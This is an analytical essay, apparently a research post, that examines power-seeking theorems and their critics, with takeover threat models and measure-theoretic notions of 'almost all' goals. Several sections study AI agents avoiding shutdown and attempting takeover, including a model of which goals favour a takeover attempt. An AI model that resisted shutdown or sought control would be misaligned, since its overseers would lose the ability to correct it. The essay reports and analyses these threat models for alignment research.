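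With n such states, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. This is 75% for three states and 99% for 99. To turn this into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set. Strictly speaking, the rewards also need an upper limit, because doubling a compatible goal's rewards gives another compatible goal, and there is no uniform distribution on an unbounded set. They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training.

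The uniform choice is the weakest of these assumptions, and their own illustration is evidence against it. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game *CoinRun* on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the far end anyway. It had learned an unintended goal closely connected to what it had seen in training. An agent that gave every new state an unrelated random reward would have had no particular reason to go there. The experiment supports the worry that training can produce the wrong goal, but it doesn't support the assumption that wrong goals are spread evenly.

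By this time Turner no longer believed that we could learn much about real systems from the theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that explains them for a wider audience, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does. The theorems treat the reward function as what the agent is trying to maximise, but in actual training, reward is a signal used to adjust a network, and the resulting network may not be trying to get reward.

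Despite this criticism, the mathematics still holds if the function stands for whatever the trained system actually pursues, but we lose the connection to anything a developer controls. Turner's note recommends the paper with Tadepalli as more realistic. In that paper, the settings can be the rewards used in training, and the outcomes are what the trained agent then does. But the theorem then requires that swapping two training rewards would also swap what the agent ends up pursuing. Turner and Tadepalli think this is plausible for very capable agents, but label it speculation.

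### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the theorems but denies that they support the argument for catastrophe. One of his objections, which he calls *premise shifting*, is that the argument requires catastrophic goal pursuit, whereas the theorems establish only shutdown avoidance. A robot that avoids shutdown so that it can keep enjoying a garden has not disempowered anybody. Seeking "power" in the technical sense does not imply catastrophe either, since an agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more options. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture.

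Defenders can reply without any premise about shutdown by treating whole futures as the outcomes and calling a future bad if people have permanently lost control of it. The share of dangerous goals is then the share of bad futures, by the argument at the start of this section. I think this reply succeeds against premise shifting, but it raises again the question of how to list the futures.

Thorstad's most inventive objection, which he calls *threat durability*, is that if the danger comes from shutdown being a single state, engineers could replace it with many. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. He gives no numbers, but suppose we keep the robot's garden, kitchen and garage and replace its off state with nine dreams. There are now 12 end states, and under a symmetric prior the best one is a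 dream with probability 9/12. So 3/4 of goals now favour entering Dreamland, the same share that favoured staying on before. With 297 dreams, the share would be 99%.

Anyone who accepts this conclusion has to accept that the threat has an easy fix. The alternative is to say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dreams as much the same. If it gives all nine the same value, the probability that a dream is the best outcome is only 1/4, as it was for the off switch. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, and the original argument against shutdown relied on that number.

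Defenders do better with the second answer. A machine that wants paperclips values every dream equally, because no dream contains a paperclip, but it cares a lot about which of many things happens in the garage. For goals about the outside world, then, shutdown is close to a single outcome. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim from "most goals" to "most goals about the outside world", and that smaller class needs its own prior. The reply also doesn't cover goals over complete histories, as we saw with the robot that could go on sending commands to a dead arm.

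Thorstad's remaining objection, *motivational inertness*, is that an agent acts on the values it has, and permuted versions of those values play no part in its decisions. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 permutations of these values. It would be strange to conclude that Thorstad was lucky to turn out harmless. His upbringing and his ability to learn made most of those permutations very unlikely, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous.

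Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial reply, since it permutes only what training has left open. Thorstad grew up among ordinary people in ordinary streets, so he had practice at living with them. A machine may have had no comparable practice at deciding whether to take over the world, so goals that differ only in that decision could all fit its training equally well. Thorstad expects even imperfect moral learning to carry over to such cases. He reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused to infect people with tumours when he asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. This is good evidence that the model could identify what people would object to, and weaker evidence about how an agent with real power would act. Counting goals can't settle this disagreement, which is about how learned values extend to new situations.

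### Random desires and risky choices

Thorstad's objections concern the step from the theorems to real agents. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that step for the sake of argument. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, and asks which options in a decision with n options she would choose with probability greater than 1/n. An option can pass this test and still be improbable, since with ten options a probability of 11% is enough.

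Gallow finds that Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, options that preserve her present desires, and options that give her more choices later. There is no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. This is compatible with the shutdown example, where the robot stayed on because that kept three end states open. If the robot had nine possible dreams after shutdown, the same bias towards choices would favour shutdown.

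Randomly chosen goals can favor certain outcomes over gambles. Suppose Sia can have one of two outcomes for certain, or take a fair gamble between two others, and that all four values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The gamble is worth the average of two values, which tends to fall near the middle, so it is the best option for only 7/24 of goals, or about 29%, while each certain outcome is best for about 35%. An attempt to seize power that might fail is also a gamble, so this bias can make it less likely to be the best option.

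Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to have from what an agent would pursue. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the milk. Gallow rejects the reply that such drawbacks will be small for a superintelligence, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and we were supposed to know nothing about its desires. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In this section's models, an action promotes a goal, by definition, if it raises the goal's expected value.

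The best response to Gallow is that resources very often give an agent more choices later. Gallow allows that this can be true in particular decisions. How often it is true depends on the decisions that AI systems will face, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions. A rigorous claim about what most goals lead to may therefore need a measure over situations as well as one over goals.

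Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more favourable verdict. Tarsney responds to Gallow and to Thorstad (2024), who raised five challenges in the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney agrees that the older theorems assume too much, in particular that an agent adds up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney instead uses a decision tree in which choices and chance events lead to one of finitely many final outcomes, and a goal can assign any values to these outcomes. The prior over goals must be symmetric under permutations and give positive probability to every region of goals with positive volume.

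Tarsney concludes that, in this setting, power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions of power, though to different degrees. But no such definition can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are three outcomes, and one option gives the first for certain while the other is a fair gamble between the remaining two. If a goal's values are 1, 0.9 and 0, then 4 of the 6 permutations favour the certain outcome. If they are 1, 0.1 and 0, only 2 of the 6 do. So we can't determine from symmetry alone which option most goals favour. We would have to know more about the goals.

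Tarsney expects power to be a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. We can check this in a simple model with uniform values. Suppose an agent can try to take control. If it succeeds, it can have any of a million outcomes, the best of which is worth almost exactly 1. If it fails, it gets some other outcome that it didn't choose. If it doesn't try, it can pick the best of m ordinary outcomes. When the chance of success is p, the share of goals that favour trying is close to

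(1 − p<sup>m+1</sup>) / ((m + 1)(1 − p)).

| Chance of success | One ordinary outcome | Ten ordinary outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 18% |
| 90% | 95% | 62% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% |

When success is nearly certain, an agent would attempt a takeover for nearly all goals, as one would expect from Tarsney's argument. At even odds, the share of goals depends on what the agent can get without trying. With only one alternative, it would make the attempt for three quarters of goals, and with ten, for less than one fifth. The exact figures depend on the assumption that values are uniformly distributed, because the value of a gamble depends on the size of the outcomes' values as well as their order. Still, in this model, people can reduce the share of goals for which the agent would attempt a takeover by giving it better options, without knowing anything about its goal.

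## Three meanings of "almost all" in infinite-dimensional spaces

With finitely many outcomes, we could use volume to measure the share of goals with some property, but we can't do this when goals are curves, as in the example of the plot partly under grass. Mathematicians have several replacements for volume in spaces of curves, and they can give opposite answers to the same question.

C[0,1] is the space of continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The usual distance between two functions is the largest vertical gap between their graphs. So the ball of radius 1/4 around a function f contains every function whose graph stays less than 1/4 above or below the graph of f.

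### Why there is no volume

Length, area and volume are *translation-invariant*, meaning that moving a set doesn't change its size. No useful measure on C[0,1] has this property. *Prevalence* (Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, 1992) gives the following argument.

Suppose a translation-invariant measure gives a finite value to the ball of radius 1 around the zero function. This ball contains infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, each centred on a tent-shaped function. The first tent rises from 0 to a height of 1/2 and falls back to 0 between x = 1/2 and x = 1, and is zero everywhere else. The second has the same height but lies between 1/3 and 1/2, the third lies between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on. At the peak of any tent all the others are zero, so any two tents are exactly 1/2 apart and the balls around them don't overlap. Each small ball lies inside the big one because a function within 1/4 of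 a tent is never more than 3/4 from zero.

The small balls are translates of each other, so they all have the same measure. Infinitely many of them fit into a set of finite measure without overlapping, so each must have measure 0. There are only countably many functions made of finitely many straight pieces whose corners have rational coordinates, and every continuous function is within 1/4 of at least one of them. Countably many balls of measure 0 therefore cover the whole space, so it also has measure 0.

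The same argument works for any radius. A translation-invariant measure on C[0,1] therefore gives every ball measure 0 or every ball infinite measure, and we can't calculate a share from either. In n dimensions the argument fails because a ball of radius 1 has only 4<sup>n</sup> times the volume of a ball of radius 1/4. At most 16 of the small balls fit into the big one in two dimensions, and at most 64 in three.

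We could require only that moving a set of measure zero never gives it positive measure. The bell curve on the line has this weaker property, although it isn't translation-invariant. But Hunt and colleagues point out that no probability measure has it in infinite dimensions. For any such measure, some set of measure zero gets positive probability when we add some fixed function to all its members.

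### Three replacements

The most direct replacement is to choose a probability measure anyway and say that almost every function has a property if the property has probability 1. A common choice on C[0,1] is the law of Brownian motion, which produces a random jagged curve starting at 0. The curve's change over any interval has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance equal to the interval's length, and changes over separate intervals are independent. Almost every such curve ends somewhere other than 0, since a normal distribution gives no single value positive probability. But because every curve starts at 0, almost every function in this sense has f(0) = 0, and adding 1 to all of these functions gives a set of probability 0. We could give the curve a random starting height, but then some other shift would cause the same problem.

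René Baire's notion of category, from 1899, uses closeness instead of probability. A set is *nowhere dense* if every ball contains a smaller ball that misses the set. A *meagre* set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and the complement of a meagre set is *residual*. For example, the functions with f(1/2) = 0 are nowhere dense, because every ball contains a function that is nonzero at 1/2, and all functions close enough to that one are also nonzero there. The same holds at every rational number. There are countably many rationals, so the functions that are nonzero at every rational form a residual set.

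Baire proved that a residual set in a complete metric space, such as C[0,1], is dense and so can't be empty. This makes category a good tool for existence proofs. Stefan Banach used it to show that some continuous functions have no derivative anywhere, by proving that the set of such functions is residual.

Which sets are residual depends on what we mean by "close". Tel Aviv University's *Typical functions like to embed* (2013), a chapter of lecture notes, compares three meanings for infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1:

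- If sequences are close when many of their early terms nearly agree, a typical sequence gets arbitrarily near every number in the interval and never repeats a value.
- If the early terms have to agree exactly, a typical sequence contains every rational number in the interval and repeats each of its values infinitely often.
- If all the terms have to nearly agree at once, a typical sequence never repeats a value, and every interval contains a smaller one that it never enters.

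*Prevalence* goes back to probability but doesn't rely on one fixed measure. In a finite-dimensional space, a Borel set (a class that covers nearly every set anyone describes in practice) has volume zero exactly when some probability measure on a bounded region assigns zero to the set and all its translates. This test doesn't use volume, so Hunt and colleagues could use it as a definition in infinite dimensions. They call a Borel set *shy* if some probability measure with compact support assigns zero to every translate of the set. Any subset of a shy Borel set is also shy, and the complement of a shy set is *prevalent*. Compactness is a strong condition in infinite dimensions. Roughly, a set is compact if, for any tolerance, finitely many of its members approximate all the rest.

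J. P. R. Christensen had already introduced such sets in 1972 under the name "Haar zero sets". In an addendum to *Prevalence*, Hunt and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that the two definitions are equivalent in separable spaces such as C[0,1].

For example, the set of functions whose average over the interval is 0 is shy. If we add a random constant, uniform between 0 and 1, to any function, at most one value of the constant makes the average 0, so this happens with probability 0. The set is shy because the same distribution of constants works for every starting function.

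The functions without a derivative anywhere are prevalent as well as residual, but proving that they are prevalent takes more elaborate noise. Suppose we add λg to a starting function, where g is a fixed function and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the starting function is −x·g(x), the sum is (λ − x)·g(x), which has a derivative at x = λ. Whichever g we choose, noise in that single direction fails for some starting function, so the proof uses random combinations of two functions.

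Shy sets have much in common with sets of volume zero. A countable union of shy sets is shy, no shy set contains a ball, and in finite dimensions "shy" means "of volume zero".

### Measure and category on the line

The notions can give different answers even for real numbers, where "prevalent" means that the exceptions have total length zero. The rational numbers can be listed as r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub> and so on. Let U<sub>1</sub> be the union of open intervals of length 1/4 around r<sub>1</sub>, 1/8 around r<sub>2</sub>, 1/16 around r<sub>3</sub>, with the length halving each time. Its total length is at most 1/2. Halving the length of every interval gives U<sub>2</sub>, whose total length is at most 1/4, and repeating this gives U<sub>3</sub>, U<sub>4</sub> and so on.

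Each U<sub>k</sub> is open and contains every rational number, so its complement is nowhere dense. Let G be the set of numbers that belong to every U<sub>k</sub>. The length of G is at most 1/2<sup>k</sup> for every k, so it is 0. The complement of G is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, so it is meagre. This splits the line into a null set and a meagre set. Almost every number is outside G by length but in G by category.

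Hunt and colleagues give an example with binary digits that can be restated with coin tosses. If we toss a fair coin forever, we can say there is a lull at n when tosses n + 1 to 2n are all tails. A lull at n has probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>. These probabilities add up to 1, so the expected number of lulls is 1, and with probability 1 there are only finitely many. But any finite run of tosses can be followed by enough tails to make another lull, so the sequences with infinitely many lulls are residual.

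Number theory has a similar example. A *Liouville number* is an irrational number that fractions approximate extraordinarily well. For every n, some fraction p/q with q at least 2 is within 1/q<sup>n</sup> of it. One example is the decimal 0.110001000…, which has a 1 in places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. A *Diophantine number* has no such approximations. For every ε > 0 there is a c > 0 such that every fraction p/q is more than c/q<sup>2+ε</sup> away from it. The Diophantine numbers are meagre but have full length in every interval, while the Liouville numbers are residual but have length zero.

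This matters in applied work too. Hunt and colleagues describe a family of circle maps, studied by Vladimir Arnold, that move a point x to x + ω + ε sin x. For any ε between 0 and 1, the values of ω that produce a stable repeating cycle form an open dense set, so a stable cycle is typical in the topological sense. But the total length of this set shrinks to 0 as ε does, so for small ε a randomly chosen ω would rarely produce a stable cycle.

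### One question with three answers

In C[0,1], the three notions can all give different results for the same property. An example is the Hausdorff dimension of a function's graph, which measures how rough the graph is. A smooth curve has dimension 1, a solid square has dimension 2, and a jagged curve can have any dimension in between.

Daniel Mauldin and Stanley Williams proved in 1986 that the graph of a continuous function has Hausdorff dimension 1 for a residual set of functions. *The Hausdorff dimension of graphs of prevalent continuous functions* (Fraser and Hyde, 2011) proves that the graph has dimension 2 for a prevalent set. The graph of Brownian motion has dimension 3/2 with probability 1.

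The explanation for the residual answer is similar to the one for the Liouville numbers. Every continuous function is close to one made of straight pieces, whose graph has dimension 1. A typical function is so close to such functions, at infinitely many scales, that its graph also has dimension 1. At other scales, it is close to very jagged functions. Fraser and Hyde's survey of earlier results shows this with two dimensions, both based on counting how many small squares the graph touches. For a residual set of functions, the lower of these dimensions is 1 and the upper is 2.

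Bayart and Heurteaux (2011) proved the prevalent answer in *On the Hausdorff dimension of graphs of prevalent continuous functions* by adding noise. To any starting function they add a random curve called fractional Brownian motion, with a parameter α between 0 and 1. A smaller α makes the curve rougher. With probability 1, the graph of the sum has dimension at least 2 − α, whatever the starting function. At α = 1/2 the noise is ordinary Brownian motion, which gives 3/2, and at α = 1/10 the dimension is at least 1.9. So for each α, the functions whose graphs have dimension at least 2 − α form a prevalent set. Countable intersections of prevalent sets are prevalent, so taking α = 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on shows that the functions whose graphs have dimension 2 also form a prevalent set.

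| | Brownian motion | Residual | Prevalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at 0 | Zero | Not zero | Not zero |
| Has a derivative somewhere | No | No | No |
| Dimension of the graph | 3/2 | 1 | 2 |

Bayart and Heurteaux suggest that category isn't "the good notion of genericity" for this question, because it makes a typical continuous function look quite regular. Their preference is reasonable, but it relies on an expectation about how a typical function should look, and category does capture a real fact about closeness.

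### Brownian motion at two sizes

Defining "almost all" by a probability measure doesn't settle the matter, because two very similar measures can give opposite answers. On the real line, bell curves with standard deviations 1 and 2 assign probability zero to the same sets. But in C[0,1], doubling the scale of a Gaussian measure can change the probability of a set from one to zero.

If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal steps, square a Brownian curve's change over each step and add up the squares, the sum is 1 on average, because each square is 1/N on average. The sum's standard deviation is √(2/N), which is about 0.04 for 1,024 steps. If we keep doubling the number of steps, the sum converges to 1 with probability 1.

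Multiplying the whole curve by 2 doubles every change and quadruples every square, so the sum converges to 4. No function can have both limits. The law of Brownian motion therefore gives probability 1 to the functions with limit 1 and probability 0 to those with limit 4, and the law of the doubled process does the reverse. Probability measures concentrated on disjoint sets like this are called *mutually singular*. Even scaling the curve up by 1% changes the limit to 1.0201, so the law of the scaled process is also mutually singular with the original.

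If the curves are goals, this disagreement doesn't affect what an agent would do, since doubling a goal doesn't change behaviour. The two laws agree on any property that doesn't depend on scale, such as where the curve has its maximum. But someone who says that "almost every" function has some property under a chosen measure needs to say which measure, even if the candidates differ only in scale.

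### Every probability measure has a shy set of probability one

Stinchcombe (2001), in *The gap between probability and prevalence*, showed that every probability measure on an infinite-dimensional complete metric vector space assigns probability 1 to some shy set. So no probability measure on such a space gives every prevalent property probability 1.

We can prove this in C[0,1]. Given a probability measure on this space, for each n there is a compact set K<sub>n</sub> with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The union of all the K<sub>n</sub> therefore has probability 1. If every compact set is shy, then so is this union, because countable unions of shy sets are shy.

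Hunt and colleagues prove that compact sets are shy by finding a suitable direction for the noise. Given a compact set K, they consider all multiples of differences between two members of K. These form a countable union of compact sets. A compact set in an infinite-dimensional space contains no ball, so this union is meagre and can't be the whole space. Some function v therefore lies outside it. A line in the direction of v meets K at most once, because otherwise v would be a multiple of the difference between two meeting points. The same is true of every translate of K, so a random multiple of v lands in any given translate with probability 0.

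The compact sets in this proof are also nowhere dense, so their union is meagre as well as shy. Every probability measure on C[0,1] therefore assigns probability 1 to some set that is negligible in both of the other senses.

We can describe such a set for Brownian motion. With probability 1, there is a constant C such that the curve's values at any two points s and t differ by at most C·|s − t|<sup>0.4</sup>. For each positive integer n, the curves that start at 0 and satisfy this bound with C = n form a compact set, and together these sets contain almost every Brownian curve. The graphs of the curves in these sets have dimension at most 1.6, whereas the functions whose graphs have dimension 2 form a prevalent set.

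Stinchcombe also has a result about repeated sampling, which explains the word "loneliness" in the paper's subtitle. Suppose we draw functions independently from the same distribution and assign each draw a tolerance, with the tolerances shrinking to zero as slowly as we like. In locally convex spaces such as C[0,1], the functions that lie within tolerance of infinitely many draws form a shy set.

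So a proof that some property is prevalent doesn't give its probability under any particular prior, and anyone with a prior in mind has to check the property under that prior directly. (Whether smallness in any of these senses should guide belief is a further question.)

### Can a seller take all the surplus?

Economists often prove that something holds except in rare cases, sometimes in an infinite-dimensional space such as the space of possible preferences. Anderson and Zame (2001), in *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters*, consider the topological notions that economists had used there "less compelling" than full Lebesgue measure, the standard notion in finite dimensions. But prevalence often can't be applied directly, because the set being studied is itself shy. For example, the values of a probability distribution must add up to 1, and that condition alone makes the set of all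 distributions shy in the vector space around it. Anderson and Zame therefore defined prevalence *relative to a convex set*, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members, and used it to study financial markets, games and exchange economies.

Relative prevalence can give surprising results. For example, almost every probability distribution on the line, in this sense, gives positive probability to the exact number 0. To see why, take the set of distributions that give 0 no probability, as a bell curve does. If we mix one of these with even a little of a distribution that gives 0 positive probability, the mixture also gives 0 positive probability. A straight path towards such a distribution therefore leaves the set immediately, which is enough to make the set shy. The same argument works for any other number.

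Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, use this example to show that prevalence lacks a familiar property of volume. Almost every distribution gives positive probability to any given number, even though each distribution can do so for only countably many numbers. With volume, averaging over all pairs of a distribution and a number would rule this out. They add that residual sets behave the same way here, but this seems to be a slip. Their argument covers distributions that give positive probability to every *interval* around the number, which a bell curve does without giving any single number positive probability. A typical distribution in the category sense also gives no single number positive probability, as an exercise in the Tel Aviv University notes asks the reader to prove.

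Heifetz and Neeman mainly study an auction problem in which a substantive answer depends on the notion of "almost all" used. A bidder who privately knows what an object is worth to them can usually profit from that knowledge, but a clever seller can sometimes take the whole profit.

Suppose two people bid for a lamp, and each values it at either £10 or £25. Their values are correlated, so each bidder thinks there is an 80% chance that the other has the same value. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so each does best by bidding their true value. A £25 bidder gains £15 if the other bids £10, which happens 20% of the time, so their expected profit is £3. A £10 bidder expects no profit.

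The seller now adds an entry fee that depends on the *other* person's bid. You pay £4 if the other person bids £25, and you receive £1 if they bid £10. A £25 bidder expects to pay 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = £3, and a £10 bidder expects to pay 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = £0. Nobody can change their fee by lying, so on average the seller gets the lamp's full value to the winner.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved in the 1980s that a seller can do this for generic priors when each bidder has a fixed finite number of types. A type consists of a value and beliefs about the other bidders. Other economists wrote that results like this "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm", because they imply that private information is generally worth nothing to the people who have it.

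The method fails if bidders with different values have the same beliefs about their rivals, because the seller then can't design a fee that separates them. Heifetz and Neeman show that a mixture of two priors lets the seller infer values from beliefs only if both priors do, just as an average of two non-negative numbers is 0 only if both are 0. So if the set of priors includes all mixtures and at least one prior that doesn't let the seller infer values from beliefs, the priors that allow full extraction are shy. This doesn't contradict Crémer and McLean, because they fix the number of types, whereas mixing two models with two types per bidder generally produces a model with four.

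Chen and Xiong (2013), in *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion. They consider priors on the universal type space, which contains every possible hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs, and show that the priors allowing full extraction are topologically generic. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction*, explain the proof. Priors with finitely many types are dense, and Crémer and McLean's result applies to nearly all of them. A scheme that works for one of these priors also extracts nearly all the surplus under every prior close to it.

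Gizatulina and Hellwig point out that Chen and Xiong's result is about extracting all but an arbitrarily small part of the expected surplus. This may not explain the conflict, because Heifetz and Neeman argue that when beliefs don't reveal values, the seller can't extract arbitrarily close to all of the surplus either. If they are right, the priors that allow nearly full extraction are both residual and shy, like the Liouville numbers. Both theorems can then be true, because "generically" means something different in each.

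The topological answer also depends on what makes two priors close. In their supplement, Chen and Xiong extend the result to stricter notions of closeness, provided that suitable finite priors are still dense. Gizatulina and Hellwig note that these priors aren't dense under some notions, so the argument would fail there. They use a method that doesn't need this assumption and also find that full extraction is topologically generic. But they agree with Heifetz and Neeman that it is unlikely in the real world, because a seller wouldn't know the bidders' beliefs accurately enough to set the fees. That is a much better reason to doubt full extraction than either kind of genericity.

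### A careful use of prevalence

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) use prevalence well in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They study rules for decisions such as college admissions. One proposed fairness requirement is that, among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college should admit the same proportion from each racial group, and likewise among those who wouldn't graduate. They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy meets this requirement, there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker they consider would prefer. These decision-makers all want more graduates but value diversity to different degrees.

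In Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem, "almost every" applies to joint distributions of applicants' characteristics and outcomes, and is defined by Anderson and Zame's relative prevalence. They exclude distributions in which many applicants have exactly the same estimated benefit from admission, and explain what can go wrong there. They also explain that in the finite case, the statement holds with probability 1 under any prior that has a density. The general statement is false for a weaker fairness requirement, so they prove a separate result under stronger assumptions.

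The proof also shows why exceptions are rare. Only one policy that meets the requirement could avoid being worse for everyone, and it has to satisfy an exact equality between groups. Moving a few applicants across an admission threshold almost always breaks that equality.

However, the theorem doesn't quantify how much worse the fair policies are, and a policy that narrowly misses the best trade-off might be perfectly acceptable. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore also simulate 100,000 applicants. There, two of the requirements force the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of academic preparation, which is a large loss.

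## Whether almost all goals are dangerous under each meaning

Suppose again that the outcome is the share x of a plot under grass, and let the goals be the continuous functions g in C[0,1]. Each such function has a highest value, so every goal has at least one maximiser. Let the human value function f be continuous too. For example, people might like the plot best when half of it is grass, with f(x) = 1 − 2|x − 1/2|.

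Nobody seems to have published a theorem about which AI goals are typical in the sense of category or prevalence, though the basic answers have short proofs. Cross and colleagues also study continuous goals, but they prove only that catastrophic ones exist, and note that finding the probability of one would require choosing a prior.

### Goals on either side of a threshold

Given a threshold η, a goal is *safe* if f is above η at all its maximisers, and *dangerous* if f is below η at all of them. With η = 0.9 in the example, a goal is safe if its maximisers all lie strictly between 0.45 and 0.55. Dangerous goals are also η-catastrophic, because wherever f is at least η, a dangerous goal stays below its highest value by some fixed margin. The probability that an optimiser ends up in that region therefore tends to 0 as the optimiser's power grows.

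Several choices of the threshold η are reasonable. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. They count only a large fall below that value as a catastrophe, so minor harm, such as a robot knocking over a vase, doesn't count. The proof below works for any η, as long as f is above it for some outcomes and below it for others.

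Let a be an outcome with f(a) > η. Since f is continuous, it stays above η on a small interval around a. Take a tent-shaped function that has height 1 at a and is zero outside this interval. Any function less than 1/2 away from the tent is above 1/2 at a and below 1/2 outside the interval, so all its maximisers lie inside the interval. The ball of radius 1/2 around the tent therefore contains only safe goals. The same construction at an outcome b with f(b) < η gives a ball of dangerous goals.

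No meagre or shy set contains a ball, so neither the ball of dangerous goals nor the ball of safe goals is negligible. Therefore "almost all goals are dangerous" and "almost all goals are safe" are both false, whether "almost all" means residual or prevalent.

We can't avoid this by choosing a different definition of "negligible". Elekes and Nagy (2016), in *Haar null and Haar meager sets*, give an argument that covers any definition under which translates and countable unions of negligible sets are negligible, but the whole space is not. Countably many translates of a ball cover the space, so if the ball were negligible, the whole space would be too. The result holds even if η is just below the highest value of f, so that only a tiny range of outcomes is good.

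A large *fraction* of goals could still be dangerous, but to define that fraction we have to choose a probability measure. Suppose goals are Brownian curves. By Paul Lévy's arcsine law, such a curve peaks between 0 and x with probability (2/π) arcsin √x. It peaks between 0.45 and 0.55 with probability 6.4%, so 93.6% of goals are dangerous. If people instead wanted less than a tenth of the plot under grass, only 79.5% of goals would be dangerous, although a tenth of the outcomes are good in both cases. If we use only Brownian curves that end at the height where they started, the peak is equally likely to be anywhere, and both figures become 90%.

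Some goals are neither safe nor dangerous. For example, a goal can have two maximisers, one on each side of the threshold. Ties like this are negligible in both senses:

- If g has two maximisers, we can enclose them in separate closed intervals I and J with rational endpoints. The highest value of g on I then equals its highest value on J.
- Take a continuous function that is 1 on I and 0 on J, and add λ times this function to any starting function. The highest value on I rises by λ and the one on J stays the same, so they are equal for exactly one λ.
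- For each pair of intervals, the functions with equal highest values therefore form a shy set. This set is closed and contains no ball, so it is also nowhere dense.
- There are only countably many pairs of intervals, so the goals with more than one maximiser are both shy and meagre.

In *Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization*, Jenkinson, Li and colleagues (2025) study which long-run behaviour of a changing system gives a function its highest average. If nothing in the system moves, this is the question of where the function is highest. They prove a stronger result, that countably many hypersurfaces cover all the functions for which more than one behaviour ties for the highest average. A hypersurface is a surface with one dimension fewer than the space of functions.

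A goal can also be maximised where f equals η, such as 0.45 in the example. At least one such outcome always exists, because f is continuous and has values on both sides of η. The set of goals that peak at a given outcome is negligible by category but not by prevalence, and the most interesting case is the outcome people like best.

### Goals that peak at the human optimum

Let c be the outcome where f is highest, and suppose c isn't 0 or 1. Let S be the set of goals that c maximises. We can call these goals *perfect*, since a machine that maximises one of them does exactly what people would like best if it has no ties to break.

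**S is meagre.** If every function in a convergent sequence is at least as high at c as anywhere else, then the limit is too, so S is closed. To see that S contains no ball, take any g in S and any ε > 0. Some other outcome y near c has g(y) > g(c) − ε/2. Add to g a tent of height ε, centred at y and narrow enough to be zero at c. The new function is at most ε from g, but it is higher at y than at c, so it is outside S. A closed set that contains no ball is nowhere dense, so S is meagre.

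**S is not shy.** We have to show that for every probability measure with compact support, some translate of S has positive probability. For example, suppose the noise consists of functions λx with λ between 0 and 1. Subtracting |x − c| from each function makes it peak at c, because −|x − c| falls away from c at least as fast as any of the noise functions rise.

For a general compact set K, let w(t) be the largest difference |g(x) − g(y)| over all g in K and all x and y at most t apart. The same w limits how fast every member of K can change.

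- As t goes to 0, so does w(t). Finitely many members of K approximate all the rest to any given tolerance, and each of these finitely many functions is uniformly continuous.
- The function w is continuous. We can split a step of length s + t into one of length s and one of length t, so w(s + t) ≤ w(s) + w(t). Hence w rises by at most w(t) over a distance t.
- The function v(x) = w(|x − c|) is therefore in C[0,1], and v(c) = 0.
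- For every g in K, g(x) − g(c) ≤ v(x), so g(x) − v(x) ≤ g(c) − v(c). This means that g − v peaks at c and belongs to S.

The translate of S by v contains all of K, so any probability measure on K assigns that translate probability 1. Such a translate exists for every compact set K, so S isn't shy. It isn't prevalent either, because its complement contains a ball. Almost no goals are perfect in the sense of category, but in the sense of prevalence it is true neither that almost all goals are perfect nor that almost none are.

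The disagreement also arises within topology. In 2013 Udayan Darji introduced a topological notion that is closer to shyness. A Borel set is *Haar meagre* if there is a continuous map from some compact metric space into the space of goals such that, for every translate of the set, the points it sends into that translate form a meagre set in the compact space. Elekes and Nagy prove that every Haar meagre set is meagre, and that a set containing a translate of every compact set is neither shy nor Haar meagre. So S is meagre but not Haar meagre. The notions disagree about S because shyness and Haar meagreness both test its translates against compact sets, while meagreness doesn't.

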